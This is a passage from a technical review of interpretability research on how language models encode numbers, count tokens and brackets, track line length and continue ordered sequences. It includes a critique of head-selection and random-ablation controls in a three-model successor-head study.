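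This weakens any argument that a model counts with a periodic code just because its embeddings contain one. Teplica's ablations of individual neurons in Distil-GPT2 are better evidence because they measure effects on the model's prediction. The embeddings of GPT-2-sized models probably contain usable periodic codes, since Fu and colleagues report near-perfect probes for periods 2, 5 and 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters.

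They also trained transformers on altered text to find out where the code comes from. Swapping number sequences between documents, which breaks the link between numbers and the surrounding words, lowered the last-digit score from 85 to 29. The score was 45 when each training sequence contained at most one number, and 77 when each contained at most eight. So transformers can learn part of the code from text where numbers never appear together, but they learn it better when numbers do.

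The periods reflect how people write numbers. In networks trained on base-15 addition, probes worked for periods 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10.

### Adding months in base 10

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "what month is six months after August?" by treating August as 8, computing 8 + 6 = 14, and then converting 14 to February. It does not move around a circle of months, though that would be a reasonable guess, since months have a natural period of 12 and the model arranges them in a circle.

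Patching provides the clearest evidence. Copying the relevant part of the model's activations from "6+8=" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Copying in the other direction, from the August question into an addition problem, made it answer 14. In this second test, the model gave either the predicted sum or a number exactly 100 too high, such as 114, in over 60% of cases, and it never answered with a month. The errors of 100 make sense if the copied code has no component that distinguishes 14 from 114.

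The addition takes place largely in layer 18 and depends on 28 MLP neurons, about 0.2% of the layer. They fall into groups with periods 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, and the model uses nearly the same neurons for months, weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. Zeroing the 28 neurons lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Zeroing all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%, so general damage is unlikely to explain the larger drop.

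The groups also show why a model would use several periods. Two of the neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. Without them, some probability moved from the right answer to its immediate neighbours, as expected when a short-period wave is lost.

Unlike GPT-2's neurons, each neuron in Llama's MLPs multiplies two separate readings of the residual stream. Feucht and colleagues found that on the cyclic tasks, about 17 of the 28 neurons use one reading for the starting item and the other for the number of steps. For example, one neuron multiplies two signals, one for hours divisible by 5 and one for offsets that leave a remainder of 1. Adding angles requires this kind of product. For plain sums such as "6+8=", however, every neuron mixes both numbers in both readings.

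The shared code fits the finding that successor heads treat "May" and "fifth" as the same position. It doesn't show that GPT-2 small continues lists of months in the same way, because Feucht and colleagues studied only addition in one much larger model. They also had to amplify the waves tenfold to steer its answers, which suggests that the waves alone may not fully control the output. They don't establish how the model converts 14 to February.

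### Where numbers depart from pure waves

Language models' number representations contain more than circles. The helix includes a straight line, and GPT-J's representations change sharply at 100, which suggests that the model treats three-digit numbers differently. The helix also did worse than a general-purpose fit of the same size on three of the six tasks Kantamneni and Tegmark tried, including integer division and multiplication by 1.5.

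*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) reports that differences in the logarithm of a number's size explain 55–63% of the variation in distances between number representations, while the number of digits explains only 8–15%. On a logarithmic scale, 10 and 20 are as far apart as 50 and 100. Pure waves with fixed periods would not produce this pattern, but the model does not necessarily use the logarithmic scale just because it explains much of the variation.

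A circle with period 100 is also poorly suited to comparing years, because it places 98 and 02 close together although one is nearly a century later than the other. Hanna and colleagues found that the vectors entering the comparison MLPs are arranged in order around a curve, but removing the directions that show this order had little effect on performance. Even after they removed all linearly readable information about the start year from the heads' outputs, the probability difference was 64.7%, so the comparison neurons must get much of the information they use in some other form.

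## Counting items, characters and brackets

The last token in " 147 148 149" is the number the model has to increment. No token in "apple apple apple" represents 3, so the model has to count the words before a successor head has anything to increment.

Attention makes this harder, because a head's weights sum to one. It averages what it gathers instead of adding it up. If a head spreads its attention evenly over $n$ identical tokens, each with the vector $v$, it collects

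$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} \frac{1}{n}\, v = v$$

whatever $n$ is, so three apples give the same result as ten. One way round this is to include a different token in the average, such as the one that marks the start of the text. If the head weights all these tokens equally, the start token gets 1/4 of the attention with three apples and 1/11 with ten, and later layers can read the count from that share.

### Two ways to count letters

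In *Counting in Small Transformers*, Behrens, Biggio and Zdeborová (2024) trained networks with one attention head and one small MLP on the "histogram task". For each letter in a list, the network outputs how often that letter occurs in the whole list. For A B D D B B, the correct output is 1 3 2 2 3 3. The main experiments used lists of ten drawn from an alphabet of 32. The researchers also worked out by hand which weights would solve the task, and found two strategies.

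In relation-based counting, attention compares the letters. Give each letter a vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others, and put a start token before the list whose vector $e_{\text{start}}$ is the sum of all the letter vectors. Without softmax, the attention score from a letter is 1 for every matching letter and for the start token, and 0 for the rest. At a B in the example, the head gathers the start vector once and B's vector three times. With the B that was already in the residual stream, the total is

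$$e_{\text{start}} + 4\, e_B$$

In a four-letter alphabet, the dot product of this vector with $e_{\text{start}}$ is 4 + 4 = 8. This product always equals the alphabet size plus the count plus one, so a single MLP neuron can compute the answer from it.

In inventory-based counting, attention ignores which letters match and simply averages the list. At a B, the result is

$$e_B + \tfrac{1}{6}\left( e_A + 3\, e_B + 2\, e_D \right)$$

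The MLP has one neuron for each letter. Each neuron subtracts 1 from the value it detects and outputs zero if the result is negative. The B neuron outputs 1 + 3/6 − 1 = 3/6. The D neuron detects only 2/6, so it outputs zero, and only the letter at the current position contributes to the result. Multiplying 3/6 by the list's length of 6 gives 3.

| Letter | Count | Relation-based: dot product with the start vector | Inventory-based: output of the letter's own neuron |
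|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 6 | 1/6 |
| D | 2 | 7 | 2/6 |
| B | 3 | 8 | 3/6 |

Both versions need a residual stream at least as wide as the alphabet, so that the letter vectors can all be at right angles to each other. The relation-based version needs one MLP neuron, while the inventory needs one per letter.

The trained networks mostly followed this pattern. With a start token, networks wider than 32 came close to perfect accuracy with very few MLP neurons. With softmax but no start token, the averaging problem makes relation-based counting impossible, and the networks did well only when the width and the number of neurons were both above 32. One network with a start token and two MLP neurons reached 99.9% accuracy. Its attention to the start token tracked the count, but it attended less to matching letters than to different ones, the reverse of the simple construction.

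In a narrower network, the letter vectors overlap, so a D adds a little to the count of B. These networks tended to overcount when trained. But counts are whole numbers, so a small error doesn't matter if the result still rounds to the correct count. Behrens and colleagues constructed a solution for 32 letters in only 12 dimensions. Softmax also helps because it can reduce the weight on partial matches to almost zero.

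Language models have tens of thousands of tokens and far fewer dimensions, so they always have this overlap. A full inventory is also implausible for GPT-2 small, which has only 3,072 neurons in each MLP. However, the comparison with language models is loose because the small networks process the whole list at once, with no mask and no information about position. When a network was large enough for both strategies, the researchers couldn't tell which it had learned.

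### Bracket depth in a sparse model

The inventory strategy turns 3/6 into 3 by multiplying by the list's length, which works because every list in the experiment was equally long. Lists in ordinary text vary in length, so a language model trained on such text can't rely on this. OpenAI researchers found a circuit with the same dependence on a fixed length in a model that counts brackets.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-2-style models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be zero. After each training step, they kept only the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the others to zero. They lowered the share of weights they kept over the first half of training, from 100% to about 0.1% in the sparsest models. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes its role easier to trace.

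To find the circuit for a task, the researchers gave every node an on/off switch. A node is a single neuron, one channel inside a head, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to the residual stream, so it is much smaller than a head. Switching a node off fixes it at its average value over the training data. Gradient descent then chose the switches to keep both the task errors and the number of nodes low. The target was a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right answer a typical probability of 86%. At equal performance, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models. Removing only the circuit's nodes severely damaged performance, so the circuits passed a test of necessity as well as sufficiency.

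In the bracket task, the model has to close a flat Python list with "]" and a nested one with "]]". Its circuit works in three steps:

1. The embedding of "[" activates a detector for opening brackets.
2. A head in layer 2 attends about equally to every earlier token and so averages the detector over the text. It writes the result to one channel of the residual stream, which serves as the nesting depth.
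3. A head in layer 4 turns this number into a yes-or-no answer. It attends to a built-in resting place, an "attention sink", unless the depth signal is strong enough to pull its attention away. When that happens, it promotes "]]".

With $b$ opening brackets in $n$ tokens, the average in the second step is $b/n$. The head therefore measures how dense the brackets are, which matches nesting depth only under favourable conditions. In these invented cases, suppose the model answers "]]" whenever the average is above 0.075:

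| Text | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | "]" |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]]" |
| Longer nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | "]" (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray "[" in a comment | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | "]]" (wrong) |

Gao and colleagues predicted both errors from the circuit and then produced them in the model. These predictions are better evidence for the circuit than a good score on the original prompts, because nobody had used the errors to find it. The error on long lists, which they call context dilution, also appears in the unpruned model and in dense models of similar ability. For the dense models, this is only suggestive evidence of the same circuit, because any mechanism that averages over the text would fail in the same way.

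The three-step account also omits 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, and the researchers merged redundant nodes by hand. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of equal ability, so the method can't yet replace the study of ordinary models.

### Line breaks in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Much ordinary text has line breaks at a fixed width. To continue it correctly, a model has to track how many characters are in the current line, although a token's index does not indicate its length. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, which Anthropic first published online in October 2025, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. In their main example, the line already has 42 characters, earlier lines imply a limit of about 50, and " aluminum." would add ten more, so the model should start a new line.

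When the researchers averaged the residual stream vectors for each character count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions captured 95% of their variation. The curve resembles the helix found for numbers in arithmetic. A linear probe can still read the count from the residual stream after layer 1 with an $R^2$ of 0.985, where 1 would be perfect, so a high probe score doesn't show that the model stores the count along a straight line.

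A curve has two advantages. On a straight line, 150 well-separated positions would require some very long vectors, whereas a curve can keep them apart at similar lengths. A linear map can also rotate a curve, which lets an attention head compare two quantities. Write $c_i$ for the vector of a line with $i$ characters so far and $w_k$ for the vector of line width $k$, which the model stores at earlier line breaks. The head's attention score is roughly

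$$(W_Q\, c_i) \cdot (W_K\, w_k)$$

where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that determine where it attends. In heads that Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, these matrices rotate the two curves so that the score peaks when $k$ is slightly larger than $i$. The head therefore attends to an earlier line break when the current line is nearly full, whatever the line width is.

The output of a single boundary head is ambiguous. One head, for example, gives similar outputs with 5 and with 17 characters left in the line. The model combines several heads whose responses peak at different distances from the edge. Near the end of the network, it represents the number of characters left and the length of the next word in almost perpendicular directions. A flat boundary can then separate words that fit from words that don't. On real text it did so fairly well, with an AUC of 0.91 (0.5 is chance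 and 1 is perfect).

Two interventions support this account. Zeroing the six count dimensions harmed line-break predictions much more than other predictions, and zeroing random dimensions had no comparable effect. Replacing the count of 42 in the aluminum example with the average vector for another count changed whether the model broke the line, even when the researchers edited only those six dimensions.

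The model builds the count by combining many heads. Five heads in layer 0 together give an $R^2$ of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers give 0.97. Each head attends to the previous line break for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over the tokens since the break. Its output combines the number of tokens this implies with an average length of about four characters per token, plus a correction for unusually long or short tokens. The line break serves much the same purpose as the start token in the small networks, because the attention it receives indicates how much has followed it. Because so many heads contribute, ablating them one at a time could easily make each look unimportant.

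The researchers also disrupted the prediction by inserting the characters "@@" into the aluminum prompt, which drew some heads' attention away from the line break. In listings of code changes, "@@" can mark a new place to count from. The researchers tried 180 different pairs of characters. Most had a moderate effect and usually left the line break as the top prediction. The most disruptive pairs were mainly code symbols, and they tended to draw the counting heads' attention away too.

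The researchers first tried patching and probing alone and made little progress. They had trained probes for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, and they learned which quantities to look for only from sparse features.

Small open models vary greatly in how well they predict line breaks in wrapped text. In *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), T-Tech wrapped text at 150 characters and found that GPT-2 models predicted 12–20% of the breaks, compared with 64% for Pythia-410M. GPT-2 XL is several times larger than Pythia-410M, so size can't explain the gap. T-Tech suggests that the likely reason is training data. The stronger models also had curved, ordered representations of the character count, but T-Tech didn't intervene on them.

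### Counting down to a target length

Dunefsky and colleagues found a similar comparison in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct when they asked it to write, for example, a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". The model has to track how many words remain before the final word. They took pairs of prompts with different target lengths and patched the residual stream at the "-word" token after the number. Copying in a shorter target made the model more likely to finish early, but the effect nearly vanished when they patched after layer 18. Heads in that layer therefore probably read the target length.

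Only three heads in layer 18 write a noticeable amount of information from "-word" to later positions. Head 28 is most active early in the sentence, head 24 in the middle and head 30 near the end. Their combined output grows steadily and peaks just before the target length.

The model can also infer a target length. After two random strings of equal length, it tends to end a third at the same length. The researchers gave the model strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters, then replaced the activations at their closing marks with those from strings of 10 to 24 characters. The model then ended the third string close to the shorter length, so the activations at the closing marks must carry the length it uses.

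As in Haiku, the current position and the target length lie on curves that line up inside the heads, so two models from different companies seem to have learned nearly the same comparison. But Dunefsky and colleagues chose the three heads by the size of their outputs and didn't report ablating them. The patching is good evidence about where the model stores the target, but much weaker evidence that the model needs these three heads.

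### Why models miscount lists

Haiku's counting mechanism works well on a task that is common in its training text. Many open models still fail to count the words in a short list, and several studies from 2026 have investigated why.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) asked five models with 1 to 7 billion parameters how many times "apple" appears in a list that repeats the word ten times. Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14, yet linear probes recovered the right count almost perfectly from most layers of both models. Llama-3.2-3B answered correctly when commas separated the words.

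Venkatesh concludes that a late MLP overwrites the right count with a fixed wrong answer. Ablation partly supports this. When the study replaced the output of the layer 26 MLP in the 3B model with its average on lists of different words, the model answered 11 instead of 14 for ten apples, and 9 for nine. In the 1B model, zeroing the layer 14 MLP left the answer at 8 for ten apples and changed it from 8 to 16 for twelve. So the MLPs affect the error, but removing them doesn't reliably produce the correct answer. This may be because the state the MLP received did not decode to the right count. With the logit lens, the 1B model's top number just before the layer 14 MLP was 12 for every list of 8 to 15 apples.

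The probe results may also overstate how well the models represent counts. The 13 prompts used for each probe differed only in the number of repetitions, so the count determined the prompt's length. A probe that detected the position of the last token would have scored as well as one that detected the number of apples.

*Character Information in Language Models* (2026) documents this kind of shortcut for letters in words. In its first test, word length alone predicted the count 43.9% of the time, while always choosing the most common answer was right 31.1% of the time. After the study removed this and other shortcuts, probes still beat the baseline in 14 of 16 models when the prompts included three examples. Models therefore encode some information about the count, but about half of that signal was present even without the question.

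A model can also encode a count in a form that its output layer doesn't use. Garcia (2026), in *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, found that the directions encoding counts are nearly perpendicular to the output vectors of the digits, with cosines of at most 0.032. Two random directions in Qwen3-8B's 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so we should expect the directions to be nearly perpendicular unless training aligns them.

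Garcia tried to repair Qwen3-8B's counting by retraining only the output vectors of nine digits. This raised accuracy from 13.7% to 60.7% when the model had to choose among those digits. Accuracy was about the same (60.3%) when the next token could be anything in the vocabulary, but it was 0% when the model generated its answer freely, token by token. When Garcia instead trained a small addition to the attention weights, accuracy in free generation rose from about 7% to 96%. The output layer is therefore not the only obstacle, though this training may have taught the model a new way to count instead of uncovering one it already had.

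Models also seem to lose some information about the count before they answer. In *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026) asked models how often a letter occurs in a word. In Qwen2.5-3B, probes recovered the count with over 80% accuracy at the end of the word, but with lower accuracy at the end of the prompt, where the model has to answer. The last layers then pushed the model towards a default answer, usually 1. Datta and colleagues found no head that specialised in carrying the count between the two positions. A late MLP can't explain the whole loss, because the signal was already weaker when it reached the end of the prompt.

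In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) gave seven chat models the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. The models made different kinds of mistakes, which suggests that they fail for different reasons. Several Qwen models and Gemma 2-27B often gave an even number for lists of odd length, OLMo often answered with one of a few mid-range numbers, and Llama undercounted. Every model counted lists of random strings more accurately than lists of common words, even though the random strings had about four times as many tokens per item. This is hard to explain if the main problem is that items are split into several tokens.

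The same mistake can need different remedies in different models. Reversing a late MLP's output and halving its size corrected 20–25% of the errors on odd lengths in two Qwen models, but only 5.5% in Gemma 2-27B. In one Qwen model, this change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct answers wrong. When a model answered wrongly, Ait Hou and colleagues could still read the true count from the residual stream in 85–96% of cases. However, they used lists of common words, where prompt length may again have helped the probe.

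In longer texts, the count itself can be unreliable. In *Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations*, Shan, Hu and colleagues (2026) scattered records through long passages and asked models for the total. In passages of about 1,000 tokens, the median accuracy of models answering directly fell from 100% for 3 records to 30% for 10 and 0% for 20. Certain heads in Qwen3-8B attend from the answer position to many records at once. Ablating 32 of them changed the answer by an average of 54.5% of the true count, compared with 4.0% for random heads in the same layers, so the model relies on them.

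The count these heads collect is imprecise. A probe for each record's place in the running count had an $R^2$ of 0.91, which still leaves a typical error of about 0.8 of a record. When the researchers instead assigned each record's vector to the number with the nearest average vector, only 46% were right. Shifting the activations along the probe's direction also failed to change the answer reliably, so the model does not necessarily use a count that a probe can read.

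The models did much better when they could reason in writing first. They listed the records one at a time, and heads attended to the next record at each step. If the list is numbered, the last numeral is the count, so the model only has to continue the sequence and the count no longer has to stay hidden in an average. The numerals probably also helped raise the share of correctly assigned vectors to 98%, although Shan and colleagues found signs of an internal counter in unnumbered lists too. However, one missed record makes the total wrong. If each step fails independently 2% of the time, the chance of listing 20 records without a mistake is $0.98^{20}$, or about 67%.

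## Successor sequences in three one-billion-parameter models

Most of the evidence on how models continue sequences comes from GPT-2 small, Distil-GPT2 and the Pythia family. In June 2026, Xu ran one experiment on three models of about a billion parameters and concluded that the method for finding a circuit carries over between models but the circuit itself does not. The evidence for successor sequences is weaker than this conclusion suggests, mainly because of how Xu chose the attention heads.

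### The models and the prompts

Pythia 1B and OLMo 1B are ordinary dense transformers. Pythia was trained on The Pile, and OLMo on a newer dataset, DCLM. OLMoE 1B-7B was also trained on DCLM, but it is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains 64 small MLPs (the experts) and uses only eight for each token, so about one billion of the model's seven billion parameters are active at a time. Pythia 1B has 128 attention heads, and the other two models have 256 each.

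Each prompt lists five days, months, ordinals or numbers in order, and the model has to predict the sixth item. Every item is a single token in all three models. Days and months wrap around, so they give 7 and 12 sequences. Ordinals up to "tenth" give 5 and numbers up to 99 give 94, so numbers make up 80% of the 118 prompts. Pythia answered 78.8% of the prompts correctly, OLMo 80.5% and OLMoE 76.3%, but these totals don't show which kinds of sequence the models got wrong.

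### Choosing heads by where they attend

A successor head's OV map turns an item into the next one, so the head is useful here only if it attends to the latest item, which in these prompts is the last token. Xu therefore scored each head by how strongly the last position attends to itself, relative to an average over other positions, and selected the top five heads in each model.

Xu then mean-ablated the five heads together, replacing their outputs with averages. Because the averages come from ordered sequences, the ablation mainly removes information about the particular items rather than any general signal that they are in order.

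As a control, Xu also removed ten random sets of five heads from the same layers, excluding the selected heads. The table gives the changes in accuracy in percentage points, with the standard deviation across the ten sets.

| Model | Five selected heads removed | Five random heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 | −21 ± 30 |
| OLMo 1B | −81 | −58 ± 18 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 | −21 ± 32 |

In Pythia, the effects of the random sets ranged from a gain of 1 point to a loss of 73, nearly twice the loss from the selected heads. The heads in the most damaging sets may matter more for sequences than the ones selected by attention score, so they would be worth identifying.

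Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, uses a simple formula for such comparisons. If $k$ of $B$ random sets do at least as much damage as the selected heads, then

$$p = \frac{k+1}{B+1}$$

For Pythia, $k$ is at least 1 and $B$ is 10, so $p$ is at least 0.18. Ten sets are too few to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, because $p$ would have been 0.09 even if no random set had matched the selected heads. Huang used 1,000 sets. This took little compute because Huang measured each head's effect once and averaged the effects within each set, but averaging ignores interactions between heads.

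Ten random sets still give a much better comparison than one. Removing Xu's original single random set lowered Pythia's score by only 3 points, which made the selected heads look about eleven times as damaging as random ones. With ten sets, the ratio is 1.8. An earlier paper, *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026), reports a stranger case. Pythia 1B normally scored 4% on a test of induction, but removing one random set of heads raised this to 36%. Eight other random sets gave an average of 8%, and Xu found no consistent explanation for the first result.

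### Five heads in OLMo's first layer

The 81-point loss in OLMo is the largest effect in the table, but it is weak evidence about successor heads. All five selected heads are among the 16 in layer 0. Every later layer depends on this layer's output, and removing five of its other heads caused an average loss of 58 points.

Ablating the selected heads did more damage than ablating a typical random set. Accuracy fell to zero, so the drop of 80.5 points was the largest possible. The random sets caused an average drop of 57.5 points, which limited the ratio to 1.4. Xu requires a ratio of at least 3 to call a group of heads a primary cause, so no group in this layer could have qualified. Xu acknowledges that random controls work poorly in the first layer.

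OLMo's layer-0 heads may not be successor heads at all. *Successor Heads* computes its score by passing a token through the first MLP and then applying a head's OV map, but OLMo's layer-0 heads run before that MLP and receive only the raw embedding. The successor heads found in other models are also much deeper, for example in layer 9 of 12 in GPT-2 small and layer 20 of 32 in Llama-2-7B. OLMo's top-scoring head puts 98% of its attention on the current token, but it could be preparing that token for later layers instead of incrementing it.

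The type of ablation may matter too. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* describes setting the heads' outputs to zero, while the June paper describes mean ablation. If the successor experiments also set outputs to zero, some of the damage could come from losing the heads' average outputs.

Even if the heads had beaten a matched control, that would not have shown that they specialise in sequences. Huang selected five heads in GPT-2 small that mattered for copying a repeated list of words, four of them in the first two layers. Removing them damaged copying more than removing any of 1,000 layer-matched sets. But the difference between the damage to copying and the damage to arithmetic was not reliably larger than for random heads ($p$ = 0.078, and 0.274 in a larger rerun).

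Controls can also be uninformative when the group is large. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) tested a group of 443 of Pythia-2.8B's 1,024 heads. The group included more than half the heads in 17 layers, so no non-overlapping set could have the same number of heads in each layer. A layer-matched set that shared 222 heads with the group destroyed 90.5% of performance, while a set of the same size from outside the group destroyed 2.9%.

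### Previous-token heads in OLMoE

In OLMoE, removing the five selected heads lowered the score by only 2 points, much less than removing a random set did on average. Two of the five are in layer 0, so the random sets may have included more important heads from that layer. Removing eight heads that attend mainly to the previous token lowered the score by 58 points.

General damage to the model probably doesn't explain this loss, because removing the same group lowered accuracy by only 6 points on the greater-than task and raised it by 26 points on indirect object identification (IOI). The size of the effect is less certain, because Xu's ten-set comparison doesn't include these heads. The group also includes head 0.1, which may do some of the same early processing as the first-layer heads in OLMo.

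Previous-token heads also matter in Pythia, where removing them caused a 28-point loss. One of them, head 3.5, was also Pythia's top "successor" candidate by attention score. It puts 91% of its attention on the previous item and only 7% on the latest, but it scores well because it puts almost none on the first three items. If those three share the remaining 2%, each gets about 0.7%, roughly a tenth of what the latest item gets. Another of Pythia's five candidates, head 7.0, is an induction head. The 38-point loss is therefore poor evidence for successor heads in Pythia.

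Xu suggests that mixture-of-experts models use previous-token heads as the basis for several tasks. The idea is worth testing on other models, but the study included only one mixture-of-experts model. OLMo, a dense model, also relied most on previous-token heads in a task that involves naming the city where a given person lives.

### When accuracy hides the damage

Xu's greater-than results show that accuracy can fail to detect a lot of damage. The prompts resemble those used to study the original greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, and all three models chose a later year 99.6% of the time. For each model, Xu removed the five heads that attended most selectively to the start year.

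Removing the heads lowered Pythia's accuracy by 69 points, while removing random heads from the same layers did not lower it. OLMo's accuracy fell by only 0.6 points, but the margin between the average logits of valid and invalid years shrank from 5.0 to 3.0. A typical valid year went from about 150 times as likely as an invalid one to about 20 times. The heads clearly contributed to the preference for later years, although OLMo's remaining margin was large enough for it to answer correctly without them.

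The choice of measure can change which heads look most important. In OLMoE, removing previous-token heads lowered accuracy more than removing the five greater-than heads (6.0 points against 4.6). But removing the greater-than heads reduced the margin slightly more (2.33 against 2.21). The greater-than task is therefore a weak example of OLMoE's supposed reliance on previous-token heads.

For successor sequences, Xu measured accuracy and the raw logit of the correct item. That logit can fall without making the item less likely if the other logits fall by the same amount. The difference between the correct item's logit and that of a chosen wrong item, such as the latest one in the sequence, would show more clearly whether OLMoE's five selected heads contribute almost nothing.

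### Five possible outcomes

Xu sorts the results of removing a selected group of heads into five categories:

| Outcome | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Primary cause | Largest effect of any group tested, and at least 3 times the random effect | Greater-than heads in Pythia |
| Secondary cause | Also at least 3 times the random effect, but another group matters more | Subject-attending heads in Pythia on IOI |
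| Correlate | The heads attend as expected, but the model doesn't need them | Heads that attend to the right name in Pythia on IOI |
| Interferer | Removing the heads improves performance | City-task heads in Pythia |
| Null | Little or no difference from random heads | Successor candidates in OLMoE |

The categories help distinguish the different ways a search can fail. On the city task, removing Pythia's five selected heads raised accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also raised accuracy. Four of the five attended mainly to the first token of the text. Xu notes that this city task result is the only clear case of an interferer.

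Xu's summary of the study lists the selected successor heads as primary in OLMo and as sharing that role with the previous-token heads in Pythia. The successor heads don't qualify as primary in either model under the stated thresholds. Their ratios of 1.4 and 1.8 are well below the required 3 and fall in the null category, which covers ratios up to 2.

### Does the circuit differ between models?

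Xu reports that, across four tasks and three models, no two combinations of task and model had the same primary group of heads with a similar effect size. This is less striking than it sounds, because combinations with the same primary group still count as different if their effect sizes differ. On the city task, removing previous-token heads had the largest harmful effect in both OLMo and OLMoE, at 32 and 38 points, so the same type of head seems to matter most in both models, though not to exactly the same degree.

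The three models would probably differ somewhat even if they shared an architecture and training data. In *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained a 51-million-parameter model six times from different random starting points, on text that included a task of recalling a code word. All six versions learned the task, but they used different sets of heads. One relied on four heads in layer 0 and kept 94% accuracy without any of the 32 heads in its last two layers, while another also needed heads in those layers. Xu's billion-parameter comparison includes only one training run of each model, so it can't separate chance variation from the effects of architecture and data.

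There is more evidence of consistency within a single family. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters used a similar algorithm for IOI, even when individual heads changed roles during training. Heads that copy the right name and heads that suppress repeated names together accounted for more than 70% of performance. But Xu found that in Pythia 1B, removing the heads that attend to the right name raised accuracy by 7 points.

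Different selection methods may explain part of this disagreement. Tigges and colleagues selected a head only if it passed a test of its function and ablating it lowered performance, whereas Xu selected heads by attention alone. Tigges and colleagues also warn that results from one model family can't show whether the same algorithm occurs in others.

In *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, Xu (2026) followed induction heads in the same three models during training. Some heads lost the induction pattern as training continued but remained necessary for the task, because they had taken over an earlier step, finding repeated tokens. A search for the induction pattern at the end of training would miss them.

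The successor experiment therefore shows only that the same attention rule selects heads with different roles in different models, which is a narrower conclusion than Xu's. It is still unknown whether the models also compute the next item differently.

### A direct test for successor heads

The missing test is to compute the successor score from the OV map of every head in all three models. For OLMoE, the first-MLP step would use the experts the model selects for each token. This test would find a successor head regardless of where that head attends.

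Pythia 1B probably has a successor head. *Successor Heads* tested Pythia models with at least a billion parameters on Roman numerals, and all of them had a head with a high score. A search through the weights can give a clear answer. In Pythia-1.4B, the best head's overall score was eight times that of the next best, while no head in GPT-2 Large passed the 50% threshold. But the Llama-2-7B head that Lan and colleagues identified as a successor head scored only 33%, so the full ranking would be more useful than a count of heads that pass.

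A high score would not show whether the model uses the head to continue sequences. The next step would be to check that the head attends to the latest item in Xu's 118 prompts, and then to ablate its direct effect while leaving the later layers unchanged. This ablation would avoid the general damage that makes the first-layer results in OLMo hard to interpret. It also suits successor heads, which seem to act mainly on the output. In Pythia-1.4B, succession accounted for 38% of the successor head's benefit to predictions when Gould and colleagues measured direct effects, but 6.5% when they measured indirect ones.

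If OLMo or OLMoE had no high-scoring head, that would be evidence of a different mechanism, perhaps one in which the MLPs do the incrementing. If a model had a high-scoring head but removing it had no effect, the model might have backup heads, and a researcher would have to remove all the high-scoring heads together to find out.

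## Whether detecting a sequence and producing its next item are separate

A successor head can increment a number in any text, so a model also needs a way to detect that there is a sequence to continue. The claim that detecting a sequence and producing its next item are separate jobs could mean any of three things:

1. Different components do the two jobs. Some respond to whether the items are in order, and others turn the latest item into the next one.
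2. A researcher can disable either job without the other. Without its detectors, the model could still increment. Without its incrementing components, it could still tell an ordered list from an unordered one.
3. The two jobs have independent circuits. The model works out the successor of the latest item whether or not it has detected a sequence, and the two results meet only at the end.

The claim that detecting a sequence and producing its next item can be disabled separately is partly guaranteed by the order of the model's layers. Head 4.4 in GPT-2 small runs five layers before head 9.1, so ablating 9.1 can't change what 4.4 does. A more informative test is to remove the detectors and check whether the model can still increment when the prompt requires it without containing a sequence, for example by using the word "tomorrow".

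Simple arithmetic rules out the most extreme form of independence, in which the two circuits only add their outputs to the final scores. Write $\ell_k(n, s)$ for the logit of the number $k$ when the latest number is $n$ and the list is in state $s$, either ordered or unordered. If one circuit depends only on $n$ and the other only on $s$, then

$$\ell_k(n, s) = P_k(n) + D_k(s)$$

Under this formula, putting the list in order changes the difference $\ell_{151} - \ell_{329}$ by an amount that doesn't depend on $n$. But a model that continues sequences should move towards 151 when the latest number is 150, and towards 329 when it is 328. So, apart from layer normalisation, at least one component must combine the order of the list with the latest value.

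### What each replacement can reveal

Suppose a researcher runs a model on " 147 148 149 150" and replaces one component's output with its output on another prompt. The prompt " 325 326 327 328" provides the same kind of context with a different value. The prompt " 149 12 203 150" ends in the same value but isn't a sequence. Three kinds of component would give different results:

| What the component does | Output from " 325 326 327 328" | Output from " 149 12 203 150" |
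|---|---|---|
| Signals that the list is in order | No effect | Damage |
| Carries or increments the latest number in any context | Damage | No effect |
| Increments the latest number only when it receives a sequence signal | Damage | Damage |

The swap that breaks the order also picks out a successor head that a detector controls. A component is therefore a good candidate for a pure detector only if that swap does damage and a swap that changes the value doesn't.

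The unordered list " 149 12 203 150" still contains 149, so head 2.4 in Distil-GPT2 would probably still find the predecessor of 150, and its output might change little. Also testing " 86 12 203 150", which lacks 149, would show whether a head needs the predecessor directly before the latest number or just somewhere in the text.

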